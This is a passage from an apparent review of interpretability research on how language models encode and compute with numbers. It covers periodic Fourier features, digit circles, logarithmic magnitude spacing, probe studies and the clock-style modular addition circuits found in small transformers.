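Researchers had already found periodic codes in small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a fixed maximum. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so it was less obvious that a general language model would use them. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2-XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. Its number embeddings had strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Embeddings from other pretrained models had similar patterns.

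GPT-2-XL got 99.7 per cent of the test sums right. Accuracy fell to 27 per cent when Zhou and colleagues filtered the fast waves out of the output of every layer, and to 6 per cent when they filtered out the slow waves instead. When they filtered only some components, the model without slow waves tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right, while without fast waves it missed by less than 6.

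They also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums without first training it on ordinary text. It developed no Fourier features and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and many of its wrong answers were off by one. GPT-2-small, trained the same way, reached only 54 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model. Training on ordinary text had evidently given those embeddings some structure useful for arithmetic.

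Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the circles differently, with one for each decimal digit. They started from the mistakes models make. When the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, as if it had misread a digit. For each digit, they trained a probe that maps an activation to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers not used in training, the probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Accuracy in most other bases was no higher than about 20 per cent, and a probe using a single circle with 2,000 positions gave the right number less than 1 per cent of the time.

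The result is more surprising for Llama than for Mistral because Llama's tokenizer turns any number up to 999 into a single token, which doesn't mark where the digits are. Mistral's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token.

Levy and Geva then tried to edit the digits. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it, modulo 10, so doing this to the 7 in 375 should give 325. They did this while Llama 3 8B was adding zero to a number. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and a close answer in about half. A comparable edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but they are probably not the only code, because so many edits failed. Levy and Geva suggest that the model also holds the number in other forms, or that some of the information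 had moved elsewhere before they intervened.

The digit circles and the helix represent the last digit in the same way, because a circle for the last digit is a circle with period 10. They represent the tens differently. On the helix's period-100 circle, a number's position moves by 3.6 degrees at every step, including the step from 39 to 40. On a circle for the tens digit, the position stays the same from 30 to 39 and then jumps by 36 degrees at 40.

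Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number digit by digit protects it against noise. If a model stored 120 only as a size, an error of 1 per cent could turn it into 121. An error of 1 per cent in the code for a single digit would be too small to change it.

### The same waves in different models

Earlier researchers used linear probes to estimate numbers from activations, but the estimates were imprecise. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that the imprecision came from the probes. They tested models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one embedding per number, so a probe has to identify numbers whose embeddings were not in its training data. Their probe gives every number from 0 to 999 a code built from sine and cosine waves, compares a transformed version of the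 embedding with all 1,000 codes, and picks the number whose code matches best.

The probe recovered the exact number with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models, and did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic scale or binary notation. Accuracy was zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so the pattern came from the embeddings rather than the probe. In Llama 3 1B, the probe failed on four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

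OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings showed little sign of a wave pattern and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require a regular periodic embedding, although this model may build a periodic code in its later layers.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the search from embeddings to later layers and from isolated numbers to ordinary text, including recipes, dates and medical codes. A new wave-based probe decoded numbers with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers of six models, and usually over 90 per cent. A probe trained on one layer tended to work on others, except the first and last. The number embeddings of different models shared their 63 strongest frequencies, although the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest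 number that gave perfect agreement.

On problems that a model had got wrong, they also pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors. Since the researchers supplied the answer, the experiment shows that later layers can use such a pattern, but not that a faulty pattern caused the mistakes.

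Models with similar codes do not always make similar mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for guessing. This could happen if the model had lost the exact digit but kept its position on the odd-even circle. Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such effect. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the link to a periodic code is only a hypothesis.

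### Spikes without a readable remainder

Much of this research relies on spikes in a Fourier transform, which are periods at which the waves are much stronger than at neighbouring periods. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Convergent Evolution* that these spikes are weaker evidence than they look. The group includes all four researchers who did the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, and they list that study among those that inferred too much from the spikes.

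All the number embeddings tested had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. They came from transformers, the standard design for language models, ranging from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, as well as from models with other designs and older word embeddings such as GloVe, which record which words tend to occur together. Even a plain count of how often each number appears in a body of text had the same spikes. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 47 or 203, so the counts rise and fall at regular intervals.

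An embedding could therefore have spikes merely because it reflects how common each number is. To be a usable code for the last digit, it must also keep numbers that end in 6 apart from numbers that end in 7. Fu and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to read off the remainder after division by some number T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

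κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 means the probe does no better than chance, and 100 per cent means it is always right. For the last digit, a κ of 85 per cent means the probe is right about 87 per cent of the time.

They trained three kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and compared them. One was a transformer. The other two, Gated DeltaNet (a recent design) and an LSTM (a design from 1997), were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token.

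| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for odd or even (T = 2) | κ for last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies only | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's waves at period 10 were actually stronger than the transformer's.

Their Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Let Φ_T be the total strength of the waves that repeat a whole number of times in every T steps. For T = 10, these include the waves with periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance. But a large Φ_T does not guarantee that a linear probe can do so, because for any threshold and any margin ε > 0, there are embeddings whose Φ_T exceeds the threshold but for which no linear probe has accuracy above 1/T + ε.

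The proof uses embeddings that consist of a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

If the numbers run from 0 to 999, with A = 5 and B = 0.03, then 36 becomes 30.09, 46 becomes 30.12 and 996 becomes 32.97. Numbers ending in 6 all map to values between 30 and 33, and those ending in 7 map to values between 35 and 38, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly by cutting the line into ten pieces.

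When B is 50, the number 36 becomes 180, 37 becomes 185 and 46 becomes 230. The numbers now lie along the line in their usual order, so their last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear probe can still cut the line into only ten pieces, and in a long piece about one number in ten has any given last digit. At best, the probe gets 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, or 10.9 per cent.

Yet Φ_10 is the same in both cases. It depends only on the average embedding of the numbers that share a last digit, and these averages are still 5 apart. Changing B spreads out the members of each group without affecting the distance between the averages. Whether a probe can tell the groups apart depends on both, and one measure of this is the largest value that the following ratio reaches along any direction v:

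variance between the groups along v / variance within the groups along v

For the last digit, this value was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

The LSTM failed because of its design. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as transformers do, κ rose to 85 per cent for odd and even and 39 per cent for the last digit. The training method also affected the results. When they trained the transformer with AdamW, as they had the LSTM, its score for the last digit fell from 85 to 72 per cent, which was still far above chance.

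A low score does not always mean the information is missing. The same transformer scored only 63.5 per cent for the remainder after division by 5, even though a number's last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe has to put numbers ending in 1 and 6 into the same group, which is difficult if their embeddings are far apart.

### What the training text contributes

To find out where the readable code comes from, Fu and colleagues trained further transformers after removing particular kinds of information. In some runs they limited how many tokens the model could see at once. In others they let it relate each number to only a few other numbers, or to none. They also replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed one another realistically but no longer matched the surrounding words. Finally, they replaced every number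 with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency.

| Change to training | κ for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Each number visible without any others | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Numbers drawn at random | Chance |

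The spikes were nearly identical in every run. In the last one, the model could still learn only how common each number was, which was enough to produce the spikes but not a readable last digit. A pattern in a model's embeddings can therefore reflect the statistics of text without being a usable code for number. The readable code draws on several sources, including nearby words, other nearby numbers and the wider context, and none of them accounts for all of it.

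Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why patterns in which words appear together can produce such shapes. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that this kind of regularity arranges words along circles or smooth curves in simple word-embedding models, and their predictions also matched large language models.

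Zhou, Fu and colleagues, who want models to calculate better, complain in *FoNE* that learned number embeddings mainly reflect how often numbers appear in text. They propose building embeddings directly from Fourier features instead. Their complaint is compatible with the near-perfect probes of Kadlčík and colleagues, because a number's value can be readable from an embedding even if frequency accounts for most of the variation.

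Training on arithmetic alone can also produce a readable code, but only if the task requires remainders. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. To get each token of the answer, a model has to add two three-digit numbers and any carry, then keep the remainder after division by 1,000. These models developed the usual spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10. Sums that never exceed 999 don't require remainders, and models trained only on those had probe scores near chance. This may be why GPT-2-XL developed no Fourier features when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch on sums that also fitted into single tokens.

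The periods come from the way people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues wrote the sums in base 15, the probes could read only the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. They suggest this is because a remainder after division by 10 or 15 can be broken into two simpler ones, such as those for 2 and 5 in the case of 10, whereas 16 has no such split.

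Remainders can be read from large pretrained models. In eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98 per cent for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, where the remainder can't be worked out from the last digit, κ was close to chance in seven of the models and 84 per cent in DeepSeek-V3, the largest.

A readable code may also help a model learn arithmetic. After further training on addition, the transformer trained on unaltered text improved faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the random numbers also kept that model from learning anything else about numbers from context, so the experiment does not show that the readable remainders caused the faster improvement.

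### Readable codes that models may not use

A periodic code may have little effect on a model's answers even when a probe can read it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) looked for such codes in five newer models as they tracked a count. In the later layers of three of them, a classifier read the last digit correctly 61 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with at most 22 per cent for shuffled data. But changing the periodic and digit features did not change the answers, except for one set of digit features in a Gemma model.

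*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports the opposite for Llama. The researchers trained probes to find Fourier features while the model added numbers, then used the probes to change its activations in tasks whose answers wrap around, as the months do. The answers moved towards the number the altered features encoded, although the probes had not been trained on those tasks. The experiments used different models and tasks, so a model may rely on its periodic code when it adds and on something else when it counts.

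## Magnitude and digit strings in language models

A numeral is a string of digits that names a quantity. Two numerals can differ in every digit and be almost equal in value, like 199 and 200, or differ in one digit and be 700 apart, like 200 and 900. Language models learn from text, so they could learn a lot about numerals without encoding how large the numbers are. The periodic codes do not show whether models encode size, because circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 together determine only a number's last digit.

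### Logarithmic and linear accounts

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave three 2023 models, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes at every layer to estimate the numbers. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values, even in the first layer. But fewer than half came within 1 per cent of the right number. A small neural network did no better than the linear probes. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode the value of numbers linearly.

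"Linearly" here means only that a linear probe can recover the value. The probes estimated log₂ n rather than n, so the result does not imply that the model spaces numbers evenly. The researchers chose the logarithm because ordinary regression is unreliable on numbers of such different lengths.

A probe also finds whichever direction best fits the answers it was trained on, so it may hide how the activations are spaced. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most and doesn't use the numbers' values. They gave six models prompts such as "7=7, 102=102, 995=995, 12=" and recorded the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from narrow ranges around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten.

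They then measured the gap between each group of numbers and the next along this direction, and fitted the gaps to α × βⁱ, where i is the gap's position in the series. If a model spaced numbers evenly, each gap would be ten times as long as the one before, so β would be 10. Logarithmic spacing gives equal gaps between groups, so β would be 1. A β below 1 means even stronger compression.

| Model | β | Correlation with the true order |
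|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 |

These models date from 2019 to 2024. All the values of β are much closer to 1 than to 10, although the value for Llama 3.1 8B means little because the numbers were barely in order along that model's direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that fits the direction to the numbers' values, β rose in every model, with the highest value, 14.9, in Mistral.

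The length of the numerals could explain part of this result. Each group has about one digit more than the group before, so a model that encoded only the number of digits would also produce equal gaps. Random letter strings of matching lengths served as a control. The main direction captured less of the variation for letters (16 to 24 per cent) than for numbers (31 to 60 per cent). In Pythia and Mistral, however, it put the letter strings in order almost as well as the numbers, with a correlation of 0.89. Zhu and colleagues also found signs of length in their probes. In the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the probes gave similar estimates for numbers with the same number of digits, and only later layers separated those numbers well.

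### Distances between numbers

Distances between activations provide a test that does not depend on a single direction. Cacioli, in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026), applied it to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models read 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five such sentences and measured the distance between the numbers in each of the 325 possible pairs. If a model spaced numbers evenly, 100 and 1,000 would be a hundred times as far apart as 1 and 10. On a logarithmic scale, the two distances would be equal.

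In each model, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 16 layers of the later half, which Cacioli had chosen in advance. In Llama's best layers, the measured distances had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with those predicted by logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 with those predicted by even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for durations from a second to a year and for lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B, where logarithmic spacing again fitted better, but with lower correlations of up to 0.79 before the last layer.

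Cacioli also fitted the distances to differences between powers of the numbers, |n₁^β − n₂^β|. This β is different from the one in the table. An exponent of 1 means even spacing, and the spacing becomes logarithmic as the exponent approaches 0. For numbers, the best-fitting exponent was about 0.01 in all three models.

Numeral length does not explain this result. With the other factor held constant, the logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distance, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent. The study provides much less evidence about periodic codes, because 16 of the 26 numbers are multiples of ten, which share one position on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Cacioli also planned to look for periodic patterns only if the simple curves fitted badly, and they did not. A model could therefore have both the logarithmic spacing that Cacioli found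 and the digit circles that Levy and Geva found.

Cacioli argues that the logarithmic and linear findings are compatible. A logarithmic curve is smooth and always rises, so a short stretch of it is almost straight, and a linear probe can recover values from it. Over a long range, the curve bends sharply. For example, 500 is nine-tenths of the way along a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000. Comparing all pairs of numbers reveals this bend.

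Logarithmic curves do look nearly straight over a narrow range, but that is not why the earlier probes worked. Cacioli says Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target fitted better than a logarithmic one, but they used the logarithm as the target in all their experiments. Their probes succeeded on numbers of up to ten digits, far too wide a range for a logarithmic curve to look straight. The disagreement between the two accounts was mainly about what "linear" meant.

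### From spacing to answers

If a model compares numbers by their positions on a logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers, as Weber's law describes for people and animals. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) had looked for such effects in the similarities between models' embeddings. Cacioli also tested the models' answers by asking which of two quantities expressed in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger.

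Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when one quantity was 5 per cent larger than the other to 89 per cent when one was three times as large as the other. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 from these answers, or a difference of about 20 per cent. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Cacioli gives a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for people. Of the two models in the original plan, only Llama was within that range. Qwen, which was added later, was also within it, at 0.18.

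The resemblance to people is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Human values also vary with the task, and people who compared brief displays of dots had a value of 0.55, close to Mistral's. Llama's accuracy also changed less with the ratio than it would if noise on a logarithmic scale caused all its errors. With such noise, a model that was right 75 per cent of the time at a difference of 20 per cent would be right only about 57 per cent of the time at a difference of 5 per cent, and almost always when one quantity was three times the other. Some of Llama's errors probably had another cause, such as misreading a phrase.

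Both models did no better than chance on durations and lengths, although their activations had logarithmic spacing for these too. The questions mixed units, and equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, produced quite different activations, so the models may have failed to convert units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit in this situation but did not. The version of Llama without instruction training had equally strong logarithmic spacing for numbers but also answered at chance. This suggests that the spacing develops when a model learns to predict text and that later training teaches it to answer such questions.

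Mistral also scored 50 per cent on questions with two ordinary numerals, because it always chose the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral could not use its number code to answer. But both models compared numerals almost perfectly in the study's intervention experiment, so the format of the questions probably caused much of the failure.

Cacioli used a regression on the 26 numbers to find a direction for size, then shifted activations along it while the models compared quantities. In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions did. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random shift. In Mistral, the effect was also larger in layer 13 than in layer 22, where the pattern was strongest.

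Early layers may hold size in a form that the model uses for comparison, while later layers keep it for predicting other text. The evidence is thin, because the effects are small and many different directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would fit the 26 numbers perfectly. Later layers might also use size in a way that a shift along one line does not disturb. Cacioli added the experiment after the planned version failed because the models had made too few errors for an intervention to change much.

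When Zhu and colleagues added a direction for the answer to a sum in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral 7B, the model gave a larger answer 73 per cent of the time. They counted any increase as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer but doesn't show that it sets a precise value.

### Why common numbers get more space

Cacioli explains logarithmic spacing by efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited resources should devote most of them to the values it meets most often. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, worked out what this implies for neurons. Suppose N neurons must cover all values of a quantity s, and each value occurs with probability p(s). Let d(s) be the density of neurons that prefer values near s. Where d(s) is higher, the tuning curves are narrower and the code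 is more precise.

Ganguli and Simoncelli look for the arrangement that carries the most information about s. They show that every neuron should have the same maximum firing rate, and that d should make the following expression as large as possible:

∫ p(s) × log[ d(s)² ] ds, where ∫ d(s) ds = N

Because of the logarithm, each extra neuron in a range adds less than the one before. The best arrangement is reached when moving a neuron from one range to another no longer helps, which means that 2p(s)/d(s) has the same value everywhere. The density must then be proportional to the frequency:

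d(s) = N × p(s)

For example, suppose a system has ten neurons, and 80 per cent of its inputs are small numbers and 20 per cent are large ones. With eight neurons for small numbers and two for large ones, 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 2 is 1.80. The equivalent sum is 1.61 for an even split, and 1.76 for nine neurons for small numbers and one for large ones.

The density also sets the slope of the internal scale, D(s), because a range with more neurons takes up more of the scale. The smallest noticeable difference, δ(s), is inversely proportional to this slope. If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, then, leaving out constants:

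D(s) = ∫ (1/s) ds = log s, and δ(s) = s

The first result is logarithmic spacing and the second is Weber's law.

Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of an integer n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77, so it fell more slowly than 1/n. Under the same theory, this gives a scale that grows with s^0.23 and a smallest noticeable difference that grows with s^0.77.

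| Frequency of n | Halfway point on the scale from 1 to 1,000 | Growth in smallest noticeable difference from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all numbers | About 500 | None |
| Proportional to 1/n^0.77 | About 109 | 35 times |
| Proportional to 1/n | About 32 | 100 times |

The measured frequencies therefore imply strong compression but not quite Weber's law. A system that needed a difference of 20 per cent to tell numbers near 10 apart would need only about 7 per cent near 1,000. The predicted exponent for the scale is 0.23, but Cacioli measured 0.01 in the models, so they compress large numbers more than the theory predicts. Cacioli regards 0.77 as close enough to 1, and suggests that the extra compression comes from numbers sharing the activation space with everything else a model encodes.

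The prediction also depends on what the neural code optimises. If it minimised the average squared error instead of maximising information, the density of neurons would follow the square root of the frequency. With frequencies proportional to 1/s, the smallest noticeable difference would then grow only as s^0.25. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a different objective from either of these.

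Number frequencies don't follow a smooth curve either. They peak at multiples of ten, as *The compositional nature of number concepts* also reports, so a code that followed them exactly would give extra space to round numbers. Cacioli acknowledges that the link between frequency and spacing is only a correlation. Training models on text with different number frequencies would test the link directly.

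### Similar numbers and similar spelling

The digits of a numeral can affect a model's judgments even if the model encodes the number's size. Marjieh and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x22B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

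The researchers tested how well two measures of distance explained the ratings. Numerical distance was based on logarithms:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp( −|log x − log y| )

For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. Spelling distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other. In some runs, the prompt also labelled each number with Python's int(), for an integer, or str(), for a string of characters.

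| Label in the prompt | Both distances together | Numerical distance alone | Spelling distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| Integer | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| String | 62% | 41% | 31% |

Each percentage is the share of variation in the ratings that a measure explained, averaged over the models. The separate shares overlap because numbers with similar spelling are often close in size. Spelling added about 12 percentage points to what numerical distance explained alone without a label, and about 8 with the integer label. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers reduced the combined share from 73 to 57 per cent.

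The question did not specify what kind of similarity mattered, so rating 200 and 100 as similar was not a mistake. To create a clear right answer, Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a chemical at a certain concentration and had to choose the closer of two test tubes. The target might be 331 parts per million and the options 231 and 357.

| Option | Difference from 331 | Numerical distance | Digits to replace |
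|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 357 | 26 | 0.07 | 2 |

The right choice is 357, but 231 looks more like the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the similar-looking number in 36.9 per cent of such problems, the 70-billion-parameter version in 11.4 per cent and GPT-4o in 0.02 per cent. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47.0, 19.0 and 0.4 per cent. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so the smaller Llama may simply have been unable to compare the longer numbers.

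The ratings predicted these errors poorly. Spelling alone explained 36 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B's, yet GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes. GPT-4o may treat spelling as a reasonable basis for answering a vague question but ignore it when a task depends on quantity.

Both kinds of distance are also present inside a model. Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one to estimate the numerical distance between two numbers and the other to estimate their spelling distance. The first probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with spelling distance. The second probe separated the two less well, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with spelling distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

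### Sizes that models encode but do not use

Mistral 7B reads 5678 one digit at a time. Probes can recover the value of the digits read so far, such as 56 from the activation at the 6. To test whether the model used this value when adding 5678 and 1234, Zhu and colleagues replaced that activation with the one from the same position in 9999, where the value so far is 99. If the model had used the value so far, it would have answered 11,212, the sum of 9978 and 1234. It answered 7,212, the sum of 5978 and 1234, so the replacement had changed only the 6 to a 9.

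*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found a similar gap when models compared numbers in different notations. Models correctly answer whether 570 or 580 is larger, but many fail when one number is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. The study tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, on numbers of 2 to 9 digits. Each prompt gave one worked example before the question.

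They also trained linear probes on the activations. In Mistral 7B, a single probe estimated the size of numbers in both notations with a median error of 2.3 per cent. On numbers in scientific papers, the error was 19 per cent. A separate probe, trained on 8,000 comparisons, identified the larger of the two numbers far more accurately than the models did in their own answers.

| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Answers after further training | Answers after training with the probe |
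|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The probe could succeed even if the models had not made the comparison. If the last activation contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear probe can compare them by subtracting one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. In four of the seven models, the trained comparison probe stayed accurate for close numbers, while probes that estimated the ratio of the two numbers did much worse. In the other three, the comparison probe was no better than the ratio probes.

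The models may also have misunderstood the task. Mistral and Llama 2 almost always chose the second number, which was the right answer in the worked example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. More examples improved accuracy, but the small models remained near chance when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other. The models were therefore less accurate than the probe partly because they were given far fewer examples, while the probe had learned from thousands.

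Probe accuracy in a model's first three layers correlated strongly with the accuracy of its answers, although the most accurate comparison probes were in later layers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that size information is more useful when available early, which fits Cacioli's interventions. They also trained the models further on comparisons, with and without an added reward for making the larger number easy to identify with the probe. The reward raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with it. Clearer internal codes may therefore help models answer correctly, but the researchers did not test this directly by changing activations during a run.

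The researchers could not probe GPT-4.1, a larger model released in 2025, but it answered 94 per cent of the comparisons correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 75 and 85 per cent when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other.

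## How models calculate with their number codes

To add two numbers, a model has to combine their codes into a code for the sum and then turn that into an answer. Researchers first worked out how circular codes make this possible by studying very small networks trained only on clock-style sums. They have since found signs of the same method in language models, along with large collections of much narrower rules.

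### Adding by rotation

Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Addition that wraps round like this is called modular addition, and small networks can learn to do it almost perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

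The network had learned to place each number on a circle and add by turning. If a number a sits at angle θₐ and b sits at θ_b, their sum belongs at θₐ + θ_b. The network stores cosines and sines rather than angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the new point directly:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

Take 36 + 59 on a circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. After removing whole turns, 36 lies at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 59 lies at 324 degrees, with cosine 0.81 and sine −0.59. The identities give:

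cosine of the sum = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −0.65 − 0.35 = −1

sine of the sum = (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, which is five steps round the circle, so the sum ends in 5.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score that depends on how close its own angle is to the angle of the sum:

score(c) = cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θₐ + θ_b) cos θ_c + sin(θₐ + θ_b) sin θ_c

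Because cos θ_c and sin θ_c are fixed for each candidate, this last step is a weighted sum, which a network's output layer can easily compute. The earlier step is harder because the network has to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b.

A single slow circle would give neighbouring answers almost the same score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. The right answer gets the top score of 1 on every circle. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, while the answer one higher gets about −2 because it is far from the right answer on most of the circles.

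Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they deleted the other 95 per cent. These deletions are much stronger evidence than spikes in a Fourier transform alone, though Fu and colleagues list this study among those that inferred too much from such spikes.

The deletions also showed that the jump in accuracy was less sudden than it looked. The circles grew stronger while the network still appeared to rely on memory, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised sums. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite grokking as a case of "principled understanding", in which a network replaces many memorised facts with one compact circuit that connects them.

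### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn the same task equally well in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. The standard one behaved much like the network above, using a method the researchers named the clock algorithm. In the other, they held the attention mechanism fixed so that it could not help with multiplication. That network still placed numbers on circles, but it used a method they named the pizza algorithm.

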